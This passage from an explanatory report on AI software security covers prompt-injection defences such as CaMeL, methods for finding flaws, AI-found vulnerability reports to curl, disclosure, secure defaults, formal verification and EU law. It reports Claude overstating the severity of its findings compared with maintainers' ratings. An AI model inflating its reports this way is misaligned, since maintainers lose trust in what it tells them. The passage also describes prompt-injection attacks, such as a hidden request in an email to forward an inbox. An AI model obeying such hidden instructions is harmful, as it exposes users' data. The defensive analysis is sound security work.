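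4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against rules about where that data may go.

A hidden request in Bob's email to forward the whole inbox may well fool the second model. But that model has no tools, and the program has no step that forwards an inbox, so the worst the model can do here is return the wrong address. The protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so an attacker can't add a step to the program by rewording the hidden text, even 250 times.

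Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks with this guarantee, while the same system without it completed 84 percent. The guarantee therefore reduced the number of completed tasks by about a twelfth. The table compares CaMeL with the other defences.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Training (PIPETTE, small model) | Under 0.5% of standard attacks; up to 10% of selected weak spots after about 250 rewrites | 65%, against 62% without it |
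| Training and filters (Claude in a browser) | About 1%, against an adaptive automated attacker | Not given |
| Limited permissions | No single rate; attacks achieve less | Depends on what the developer removes |
| Human approval | Depends on the user | Depends on the user |
| CaMeL | None that change the plan or break the data rules | 77%, against 84% without it |

The percentages for training and CaMeL come from the same set of tasks but from different models, so the rows show how much each defence reduces its own agent's performance, but can't be used to judge which agent is better.

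CaMeL's guarantee also has limits. A dishonest email can still produce a dishonest summary, because the second model has to rely on the email's contents. The design is poorly suited to some requests, such as doing whatever is on a colleague's list, because the plan then has to come from the list. Somebody also has to write the rules about where data may go, and rules that are too strict will block honest work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that the programs use a restricted form of Python that is still flexible enough to make it hard to prove how information will flow, and suggests a simpler language built for security.

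Microsoft's own design, FIDES, also labels data by where it comes from, but none of the agents that Wang, Li and Tian examined used such labels. A developer who adopts CaMeL has to rebuild the agent around it and accept that some tasks will fail every day, to stop attacks that may never come. Developers can add training and filters to an existing product without its users noticing.

CaMeL is more compatible with the NCSC's argument than it might seem. David C cites it as one of the first major publications on limiting prompt injection through design, and it assumes that the model reading the email can't be trusted. The NCSC's argument conflicts more sharply with the view that training alone will be enough. Training is probably already enough for an assistant that summarises recipes. But an agent that can read a company's files and send email to anyone has to withstand attacks from any stranger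 who writes to it, and an attack success rate of 1 percent is far too high.

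## How are these gaps found?

No single method would have found all the gaps described so far. An internet scan can find a Ray cluster that requires no login, but not a poisoned document in a training set or a malicious model file on a laptop. The method also affects how common each kind of flaw appears, because people mostly count the flaws they look for.

### Scanning the internet

To scan the internet, researchers send short requests to a huge number of addresses and record which machines answer and what software they seem to run. Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, used the search engine Shodan to examine more than 313,000 servers between September and mid-December 2025. Nearly 230,000 hosted Ollama at some point, but only about 113,000 answered basic queries the way Ollama should. The others may have gone offline, changed address or been decoys,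 so the same scan supports two totals, one twice the size of the other. (Oligo's count of exposed Ray servers was also about 230,000, but that is a coincidence.)

Other totals need similar care. The scan found more than 35,000 servers running ComfyUI, a program for generating images, but a single cloud company may have been installing it automatically on the machines it rented out. If so, the total would reflect that company's decision rather than carelessness by thousands of separate owners.

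Scans are good at finding neglected servers. The exposed Ollama servers were on average about as old as the versions they ran, which suggests that most owners install the program once and never update it. The researchers also found 1,467 exposed MCP servers, and on 70 machines anyone could use a tool that runs database commands.

A scan can't reach private networks, and it doesn't show whether anyone has broken in. To find out what an exposed server contains, researchers have to look inside it, much as an intruder would. Girnus and colleagues found 2,500 exposed Chroma servers, which store text for language models to search, and looked inside a sample of them. A model on an isolated machine sorted the documents into categories. The researchers then discarded the text, so nobody could check the model's work, and they advise taking the results with "a large pinch of salt".

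### Honeypots and investigations

A honeypot shows what attackers do, which a scan can't. João Godinho of the security company Bitsight used honeypots to follow RondoDox, a botnet (a network of hijacked machines that one group controls). Godinho's *RondoDox Botnet* reports attempts to exploit 174 different flaws between May 2025 and February 2026, with up to 15,000 attempts in a day. Of these flaws, 148 were listed in CVE, the public register of security flaws, and another 15 had public demonstration code. Godinho found neither a listing nor code for the other 11, so an organisation that relied on the register would not have known about them.

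A honeypot only records attacks that reach it, and an attacker who studies one company has no reason to attack a decoy. Decoys can also give misleading results. One RondoDox attack needed two requests, but the decoys received only the first. Godinho couldn't tell whether the attackers had made a mistake or the decoys had failed to answer convincingly.

The security company VulnCheck avoids that problem by using real vulnerable software as bait. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. Its decoys recorded attacks on 61 of them, or about one in eight. The rest of the evidence came from other organisations.

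Investigators who start from a break-in can find flaws that nobody knew to look for. Amazon discovered the MONAI Label flaw this way. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) dates the campaign's start to 8 September, 73 days before the flaw's CVE entry. But each investigation covers only one attacker, and this one depended on the attacker leaving a server open. Many victims never learn of the break-in, so no one investigates it.

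### Audits and bug bounties

In a source code audit, someone reads a program's code to look for mistakes. An audit can find a flaw before anyone exposes a server or attacks it, as the Politecnico di Milano study did with the six flaws in Keras and Skops.

The number of flaws that audits find depends heavily on where people look. Girnus and colleagues counted 194 new CVEs in AI software and hardware in 2020 and 539 in 2021. They attribute the jump to Google's systematic audit of TensorFlow, so AI software had probably not become much less safe in that year. Auditors may also see what a program does without knowing where people run it. An auditor can see from Ray's code that it runs the jobs it receives, but whether this is dangerous depends on who can reach it over the network.

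Bug bounties pay outsiders to find flaws. TrendAI's programme, the Zero Day Initiative, had received 35 AI-related submissions, of which 8 (23 percent) were critical, compared with 11 percent of all AI-related CVEs with a severity score. Girnus and colleagues think this indicates what determined attackers look for. A simpler explanation is that people who hope to be paid look for serious flaws, and 35 cases are too few to conclude much more. Fifteen of the submissions concerned Nvidia's products, so they provide little evidence about small research projects that nobody pays to test.

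### Red-team exercises

Some flaws can't be found by reading code, so red-teamers look for them by attacking the system with its owner's permission. For a language model, this mostly means trying many inputs and watching what it does. In the public prompt injection contest described earlier, about 272,000 attempts exposed weaknesses in all 13 models.

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but failed attacks don't prove that a system is secure. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent (the upper end of a standard 95 percent confidence interval). At that rate, an attacker who made a million similar attempts would succeed about 3,000 times. Red-teamers are also limited to attacks that they devise or their software generates.

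### Project Glasswing

AI systems can now search code for flaws much faster than people can check the results. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how people check what the model finds. Staff at Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduce the problem, reassess its severity, look for an existing fix and write to the maintainers. Sometimes they skip these checks because the maintainers have asked for the raw reports.

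The following table compares the project's open-source results in May and November. The May figures come from Anthropic and Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures come from KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of the same dashboard.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
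| Checked by people | 1,752 (only those the model rated serious) | 6,376 |
| Share of those judged valid | 90.6% | 94.2% |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them, up from 6 percent in May. That is still low, though many of the reports were probably recent. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the results "a staggering failure" because Anthropic's ledger marks only 217 of the 37,966 findings as fixed. KIberblick shows that this is too harsh. Most of those findings had not reached a maintainer, and Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 patches, including those from maintainers who never answered the report.

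Anthropic's 94.2 percent figure covers only the sixth of the findings that people had checked, and it counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix as valid. Claude also overstates how serious its findings are. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5 percent of the findings that both it and the maintainers had rated as high or critical, compared with 51.3 percent for the maintainers.

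The security writer Bruce Schneier has a different complaint. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objects that Anthropic withholds details and expects people to trust its figures. Anthropic's reason is that publishing details before users have updated would help attackers. This is the normal practice, but it does mean that outsiders can't check most of the findings. (VulnCheck sells information about flaws, and Anthropic sells the model, so neither is a neutral judge.)

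### What one maintainer received

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data transfer program that runs on phones, cars and servers. Curl isn't AI software, but Stenberg has written in unusual detail about receiving reports of flaws found by AI.

In May 2026 curl received a Mythos report that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in about 178,000 lines of code. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, says that the security team spent several hours on them and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Of the other four, one was an ordinary bug and three were limitations that curl's documentation already described, much like the missing login in Ray.

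Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing", but considers AI tools in general far better than older code analysers. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so Mythos had fewer easy bugs left to find. Stenberg had not yet seen an AI tool report a new kind of vulnerability, only new examples of familiar kinds.

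A scan that finds one flaw may have missed others. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced a release in October that would fix 22 flaws, including one of high severity. Programmers may have introduced some of these after May, but probably not all.

Curl later joined OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic had launched because people could not keep up with checking its findings. By then, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), its models had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and people had checked about 6,000. On 5 November curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email, as Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, recounts. The team's verdicts were:

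| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

In the last case, following the advice would have introduced the very vulnerability that the report warned about.

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91 percent) identified something wrong with the code, but only 11 percent were vulnerabilities. Much of the difference from Anthropic's 94.2 percent therefore comes from disagreement about which bugs matter for security. Stenberg also notes that the curl project now treats far-fetched security problems as ordinary bugs more often than it used to. Curl is unusually well tested, and a neglected research project would probably have more serious flaws left to find.

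### From a private report to a public CVE

The usual way to report a flaw is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainers privately and gives them time to fix it. Curl's process is typical, as Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, describes it:

1. The finder sends a private report, which only the finder and curl's security team can read.
2. The team checks whether the problem is real and affects security. Most reports fail at this step.
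3. If the flaw is valid, the team and the finder work out what triggers it, agree on its severity and write a first patch.
4. The team publishes an advisory and a CVE entry, usually at the same time as the version that contains the fix.

People who find a flaw normally set a deadline for publishing it, so that maintainers can't keep it secret forever. Anthropic follows the industry convention of publishing after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one is released sooner.

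The second step has become the bottleneck. Curl received three or four reports a week in September 2025. For part of October 2026 it received about ten a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. The group that issues CVE numbers for many JavaScript projects stopped work for almost three weeks that autumn to give its volunteers a rest. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, reports that it published a record 34 CVEs in September even though it closed on the 17th.

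In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced that from 26 October people should report curl flaws of low or medium severity publicly instead of privately. More than 90 percent of past submissions were below high severity. Attackers can read public reports, but so can anyone willing to help, and secrecy protects less when many people have tools that can find the same flaw. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

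### Where AI flaws fit badly

Coordinated disclosure works best when everyone agrees there is a mistake and somebody can fix it in a new version. AI systems often fail to meet one of these conditions.

Ray's maintainers still dispute CVE-2023-48022 because they intended the behaviour. The private period helps little in such a case, since the maintainers don't plan to write a patch. The finder can publish after 90 days, but that tells attackers about the gap without giving users an update. Staying silent would leave users unaware of a danger that attackers might find anyway.

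A CVE entry normally lists which versions of a product are affected and which one fixes the problem. A flaw in a model's behaviour may have no fixed version, because training a model to resist prompt injection stops some wordings from working but not others. It is also unclear who should get the report. Some strategies in the prompt injection contest worked against several companies' models, so someone who reports one to a single company leaves the others exposed.

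A provider can also change its service without telling anyone, as happens with ordinary software. In May, 9 of the 97 patches that Anthropic knew of had no CVE or advisory, and Anthropic has used Claude to search for such patches. Outsiders can search open-source code for them, but they can't inspect a model that runs only on its provider's servers. If an attack stops working, the finder may not know whether the provider fixed the cause or blocked one wording, or whether the attack failed by chance.

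Longpre and colleagues proposed three remedies in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). The first is a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, along with rules of conduct for researchers. The second is for providers to accept reports about a wide range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. The third is a shared system for sending each report to every company affected by the flaw, which would help with attacks that work on several models.

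Bug bounties now accept flaws in AI programs, and the EchoLeak flaw has a CVE number even though customers had no update to install. Anthropic's public ledger lets outsiders follow each flaw that Claude found in other people's programs, but it doesn't list flaws that other people found in Claude. None of these systems passes a report about one company's model to the other companies whose models share the weakness.

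### How soon attacks begin

Godinho's decoys first recorded the RondoDox botnet trying to exploit Ray's browser flaw, CVE-2025-62593, on 24 November 2025, two days before the flaw's CVE entry appeared. Code demonstrating the flaw was already public, so the botnet's operators did not need to discover it themselves. They also made a mistake, and Godinho concludes that the attack would not have worked as they sent it.

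CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 17 August 2026, 264 days after the CVE entry. CISA counts failed attempts against decoys as exploitation, so the botnet's attempts could in principle have qualified the flaw in November 2025. CISA may not have known about them, or may have waited for stronger evidence. Either way, anyone who used the catalogue to decide when to update Ray would have waited almost nine months too long.

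RondoDox was usually slower. Godinho dates the botnet's first use of 11 flaws from 2025, and the median delay after the CVE entry was more than three months. Other attackers can be much faster. *OpenSSH flaw exploited in the wild just hours after disclosure (CVE-2026-123158)* (Markovic, 2026) reports that attacks on OpenSSH, a common program for logging in to remote machines, began within nine hours of a flaw's disclosure.

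VulnCheck's figures cover many more cases. Among the flaws it listed in the first half of 2026, the median time from the CVE entry to the first evidence of exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 days in 2025. But the share that attackers had exploited on or before the day of the entry also fell, from 28.9 to 23.4 percent. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, roughly as many as in earlier years. This is some evidence that attackers are getting faster, but not that they have suddenly started exploiting every flaw immediately.

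These measurements depend on which date counts as disclosure. The fix for MONAI Label was visible in its source code 32 days before the CVE entry. Somebody who measured from the entry would give attackers no credit for reading the code in that time. (In this case they didn't need to, because the AI agents had found the flaw in September.)

### More flaws, more attackers or more attention?

CISA's catalogue gained several AI entries in 2026, including LiteLLM, GPUStack, Ray and MONAI Label. VulnCheck's longer list had 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of the year, almost 6 percent of the total. A rise in such lists can have three causes, because

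listed flaws = known flaws × share that attackers exploit × share of those that someone detects

For software in general, most of the recent change is in the first term. Garrity reports 45 percent more new CVEs in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10 percent more newly listed exploited flaws. The product of the other two terms must therefore have fallen by about 24 percent (1.10 ÷ 1.45 ≈ 0.76). Attackers may catch up, since they exploit many flaws months or years after publication. So far, they have exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that AI tools discovered, or 1.3 percent, which is close to the rate for all flaws.

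Girnus and colleagues counted 2,130 new CVEs in AI products in 2025, 35 percent more than in 2024, while CVEs in general rose by 18 percent. But a CVE's date shows when somebody registered a flaw, not when a programmer created it. Rapid7, a security company, found that disclosures of missing authentication rose by 247 percent in a year. Many of those programs had probably never had a login, and people had only recently started to treat that as a flaw.

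VulnCheck's decoys also recorded attacks on 10 of the 28 AI flaws. Intruders who got in through Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, installed programs to mine cryptocurrency and stole passwords and keys, probably for services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Garrity says exploitation of AI products increased but gives no earlier count to compare with the 28.

Greater attention explains part of the rise in CISA's catalogue. CISA was late to add the Ray flaw, listing it in 2026 though attackers had tried to use it in 2025. The catalogue also misses attacks, as CISA had not listed either of the Langflow flaws when Garrity wrote. The label "AI" has become broader too. eSecurity Planet's report on attacks against AI infrastructure included Starlette, a general toolkit for web services that many AI programs use.

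The increase in known flaws and in attention is well documented. The number of attackers has probably increased too, given how much computing power and how many account keys AI servers now hold, but nobody has measured this separately. Measuring it would require running decoys with the same AI software, in the same places, for several years.

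## Which repairs hold, and who has to make them?

Finding a flaw protects users only once someone changes the software or how people run it. Maintainers can warn about the danger in the manual, add a protection that users may turn on, or publish a patch. They can also make the program secure by default, meaning that it is safe as installed unless a user makes it less safe. In some cases they can redesign the program so that the dangerous action is impossible. These repairs differ mainly in how much users have to do.

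### What happens to users who do nothing

| Repair | What users have to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in the manual | Find it and follow it every time | Ray's advice to isolate clusters, which many owners did not follow |
| Optional setting | Learn that it exists and turn it on | PyTorch's restricted loading before version 2.6 |
| Patch | Install the new version | The security fixes in Keras 3.9, which users of older versions lack |
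| Safe default | Upgrade, then leave the protection on | PyTorch's restricted loading since version 2.6 |
| Design without the dangerous act | Move to the new design | Safetensors, whose files can't name a function to run |

A script that tries every address will find the installations that haven't changed, so protection against large-scale attacks depends on how many have. Suppose that a share u of installations move to a new version that includes a login. If the login is optional and a share a of those users turn it on, the share of all installations that require a login is

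u × a

If the login is on by default and a share d of those users disable it, the share is

u × (1 − d)

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 60 percent of users upgrade and a tenth of those change the login setting, whether it starts on or off. Changing only the default from off to on would then raise the share of protected installations from 6 percent to 54 percent.

Even protecting 54 percent of the vulnerable targets may not discourage an attacker. In the hypothetical scripted attack on a million targets, 5,000 of them yielded $20 each and the attack cost $20,000, so it stays profitable until 80 percent of the vulnerable targets are safe. If a tenth of the owners who upgrade disable the login, about 89 percent of owners have to upgrade before the attack stops being profitable. Until then, the default helps the owners who have it, but the attacker can still profit from attacking the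 others.

When a company runs the software itself, a patch reaches effectively all users. Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak reached every Copilot customer without anyone installing anything. A patch to a hosted service can therefore protect more people than a safe default in downloaded software.

Ollama is another exception to the ranking. Its default is safe, yet many owners exposed their servers anyway, presumably to use their models from another computer. People change a default when it keeps them from doing their work. Requiring a login whenever an owner opens Ollama to other computers might protect more people than the current default does.

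A repair also protects only against attacks that use the gap it closes. Turning on MONAI Label's login would not have stopped someone with an annotator's account from exploiting the upload flaw. Loading a safetensors file can't run code hidden in it, but the model it contains may still be poisoned. CaMeL can't stop a misleading email from producing a misleading summary.

### The price of a safe default

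A new default can break something that used to work. Restricted loading rejected at least one model in about 15 percent of the popular repositories that offered only Pickle files. A Ray cluster that requires a token rejects any machine that doesn't present it. Ray's guide warns that a new member can be rejected even if it runs on the same computer and the token is already there, because the user has to change a setting for that member too.

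Someone with that problem can spend an afternoon setting up tokens or turn off the login with one setting. Turning it off is reasonable on a closed network, where tokens would add very little security. But if the cluster later moves to a rented machine with a public address, people may forget that the login is off.

Sometimes a developer makes the choice for the users. People who load flair's models lose PyTorch's restricted loading without having decided anything.

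A slightly weaker default can therefore protect more people than a strict one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one loader stops every malicious file but blocks so many harmless ones that 20 percent of users turn it off. Another misses 5 percent of malicious files, but only 2 percent of users turn it off. If attacks fall evenly on all users, the strict loader stops 80 percent of them and the lenient one stops 93 percent. This is a good practical reason for work like PickleBall, which tries to block fewer harmless models.

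Narrow exceptions help for the same reason. A PyTorch user whose model won't load can allow one extra function and keep the rest of the check, whereas Ray's opt-out removes the login entirely.

### Protection from the surrounding platform

Companies that run software for others can protect it without waiting for its maintainers. In version 3.0 of OpenShift AI, its platform for running AI work, Red Hat automatically applies a "controlled network environment" to every Ray cluster that a customer creates. The platform blocks traffic from outside the cluster, makes the cluster's machines prove their identity to one another, and encrypts what they exchange. Users reach the dashboard through the platform's ordinary login.

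Ray's maintainers had always told users to arrange something like this, but Red Hat's customers get it without having to set it up themselves. The platform also creates and manages the machines' certificates, so users don't have to copy a token to fifty machines. The change doesn't help people who run Ray elsewhere, and Red Hat, which sells the platform, gives no figures on how many clusters it covers. The company has started contributing the changes to KubeRay, an open-source tool for running Ray, so other users may eventually benefit.

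Other protections limit what an intruder can do after getting in. Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions it needs. Sandboxing means running it isolated from the rest of the machine. RAND lists overly broad permissions, shared credentials and weak isolation among the common failures of high-risk AI systems.

Logins and patches reduce v in the condition for a profitable attack, the share of targets that yield anything, while least privilege reduces g, the gain from each of those targets. In the hypothetical attack, cutting the gain from $20 to $4 would eliminate the profit, as would protecting 80 percent of the vulnerable targets.

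How much an owner can reduce an attacker's gain depends on what the attacker wants. A program that trains a model rarely needs full access to its owner's cloud account, so the owner can remove that access and leave much less to steal. But the program does need processors, which an intruder can also use to mine cryptocurrency.

### Machine-checked proofs

A patch fixes one mistake, but testing can't show that no others remain. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property for every input the proof covers. A separate program checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the person or AI system that wrote it. Until recently, writing these proofs took experts years, which made formal verification impractical for most software.

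Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. For 239 of these tests, Claude proved that the program would exit normally, with no crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Claude also found and patched bugs, some of which had gone unnoticed for years.

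This is a much stronger result than testing can give, because a correct proof allows no exceptions among the inputs it covers.

But the proofs apply to a simplified computer, a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory on which each program does one thing at a time. They also rely on a mathematical description of how Linux behaves. Most servers use other processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports two security companies' proof about a complete program for x86, a type of processor that is harder to describe but much more widely used. The 239 tests also don't reach every part of the 123 libraries, so other bugs may remain, and Claude found no proof for some of the tests.

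Somebody also has to write down what the program should do. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's AI agents proved security properties of the code that the messaging app Signal uses for encryption. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that describe the processor and the properties to prove. A mistake in those 26,000 lines could make the proof meaningless, and they are still a lot for people to check.

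Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, choosing the right specification becomes the hard part. Ray could pass a proof that it never crashes and still run a stranger's code, and so could Python when it opens a malicious Pickle file. A proof would have caught MONAI Label's upload flaw only if somebody had thought to specify that files must stay in the image folder. Nobody knows how to write a similar rule that defines which sentences a language model should obey.

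Proofs that a program won't crash are best suited to implementation mistakes, such as the missing length check that the Morris worm exploited or the PyTorch flaw that let a malicious file corrupt memory. They can't make up for a missing threat model. Proofs of other properties could help with designs such as CaMeL, where ordinary software enforces written rules about where data may go.

Verified software can still fail. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of one developer of verified code, describes how a bug in an internal part of libcrux, a formally verified cryptographic library, made the library give wrong results. Bhargavan (2026), writing for a company that makes such libraries, says in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that the company is revising its documentation to state more clearly what its proofs guarantee. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026)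 wants people to name the properties they proved instead of calling software "formally verified". This would help buyers, who might otherwise treat the label as Keras users treated "safe mode".

### What the standards ask of each group

Maintainers control the default settings and usually decide which attacks count as flaws. Anthropic notes that maintainers are unlikely to fix some of the real bugs Claude finds, for example because those bugs are outside the project's threat model. The organisation that deploys the software decides whether to put it on the public internet. Cloud and model providers can change thousands of installations at once.

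In 2023 the UK's NCSC and the US agency CISA published joint guidelines for secure AI system development. The guidelines recommend making the most secure setting the only option where possible, and otherwise making the default secure against common threats. They also tell developers of AI components to take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain. Companies don't have to follow any of these recommendations.

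ETSI, a European standards body, built on the guidelines and on a UK code of practice, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. It adopted the resulting standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025, and set 30 September 2026 as the date for its members to adopt it nationally. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) divides most of the work among three groups:

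- Developers create or adapt the model or system. They have to analyse threats, test what they release and provide security updates where possible.
- System operators deploy the system and maintain it. They have to test it first, keep records of what it does and pass updates on to users.
- Data custodians control who may use the data and are responsible for its integrity.

The standard covers many of the gaps in research designs. An AI system may have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to work. Developers have to publish hashes for the model components they share and document where public training data came from. They should also record the address and date of each page, so that they can check later whether a reported poisoning attack affected their data.

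The standard is weaker on defaults than the 2023 guidelines. Developers and operators have to consider the risks of each new setting, but no provision requires software to arrive with a login turned on. The standard also allows for threats that developers can't resolve. Developers have to tell operators about these threats, and operators have to tell users. For a problem like prompt injection, this may amount to a warning, the weakest repair in the table. A warning is still useful, because an operator who knows that a model can be manipulated can limit what it can access.

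Cloud companies that only rent out machines get little attention. Operators who use them should make sure their contracts support the other requirements. Paying so little attention to these companies seems like a missed opportunity, since one of them may have been responsible for many of the exposed ComfyUI servers. Changing that company's installation process could have protected more servers than sending letters to their owners.

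### When a research tool becomes a product

The EU's AI Act makes some of these duties legally binding. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change the systems' behavior by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to make a model make mistakes. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as scoring exams, sorting job applications, deciding who gets a loan, and controlling safety functions in transport.

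The Act does not specify how resistant a system has to be. The official text, which DATUREX reproduces, calls for solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". It is unclear whether a recruitment tool would comply if one hidden instruction in fifty fooled it. Technical standards should eventually make this clearer, and companies that follow the official ones will be presumed to comply. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. ETSI's standard doesn't yet give a company that legal presumption.

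EU lawmakers postponed the rules in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because of the missing standards. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the article now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

The EU AI Act excludes systems developed and used for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 25*. Research on other systems is also outside the Act until somebody puts the system on the market or into service. ETSI makes a similar exception for academics whose systems nobody will deploy.

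If a university group publishes a model that summarises documents, and a company builds it into a product that ranks job applicants, the group's research is still exempt but the product is not. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that companies that repurpose somebody else's system for a high-risk use take on the duties of its provider. So do companies that substantially modify such a system or sell it under their own name. The company therefore has to meet Article 15, even if it doesn't change the researchers' code.

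This puts the duty on the company that earns money from the product and knows who will use it. But the company may not know what the researchers assumed. Under ETSI's standard, an operator who uses a poorly documented or insecure component has to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, add protections and share the documentation with users. The researchers could make this much easier by writing a few lines about who they expected to use the model.

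The exemption depends on a system's purpose, regardless of whether attackers can reach it. If a university ran an annotation server purely for research and left it open to the internet with patients' scans on it, the server might still fall outside the AI Act, though data protection law would probably apply to the scans. Article 15 also covers AI systems, not every program they depend on, so a general tool like Ray is relevant only as part of a high-risk system.

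The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers software and connected devices more broadly. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to make their products secure by default. Reporting duties start earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours.

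People who give away open-source software outside any commercial activity are exempt. Foundations and similar bodies that support open-source software for commercial use have lighter duties and don't face fines. A manufacturer that builds a free component into a product has to check it, report any flaws to its maintainers and share any fix it writes. Ray's status is less clear than that of a student's project, because Anyscale develops the free version and also sells services based on it.

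### Should maintainers be liable?

The argument for giving maintainers legal duties is that they can often prevent harm with the least effort. One team can change a default once, whereas thousands of owners would each have to read, understand and follow the manual. If a warning is enough to escape responsibility, maintainers have little reason to do the extra work. The harm then falls on the victims, who may be customers of a company that used the software. Those customers had no chance to read the warning.

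Many maintainers are unpaid, and a law can't make them continue. A student who might be sued for a flaw could keep the code private or take the project down. Copies already in use would then have nobody to repair them, which is worse for users than a slow maintainer. Fear of a lawsuit also gives a group a reason not to admit that its software is unsafe on the internet.

Maintainers are also short of time. By 22 May 2026, they had acknowledged about 91 percent of the reports from Anthropic's scans but had patched few of the flaws, according to figures in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026). A threat of legal action would not have given them more time to write patches.

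The Cyber Resilience Act puts most duties on companies that sell products, a compromise that addresses the strongest arguments on both sides. Companies that profit from free software can pay for checks that volunteers can't afford, and volunteers can keep publishing. The compromise works less well if companies only forward their scanners' output, because each report adds to the maintainers' queue. The duty to share fixes helps only when a company has written one.

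The compromise also leaves out free software that nobody sells and that people run for themselves, as on many of the Ray and MONAI Label servers that attackers were looking for. The most useful changes for these servers are probably for maintainers to voluntarily add safe defaults, and for the universities and cloud companies whose networks the servers use to isolate them. The claim that legal duties would drive volunteers away is still a prediction, since the Act's main requirements don't apply until December 2027.
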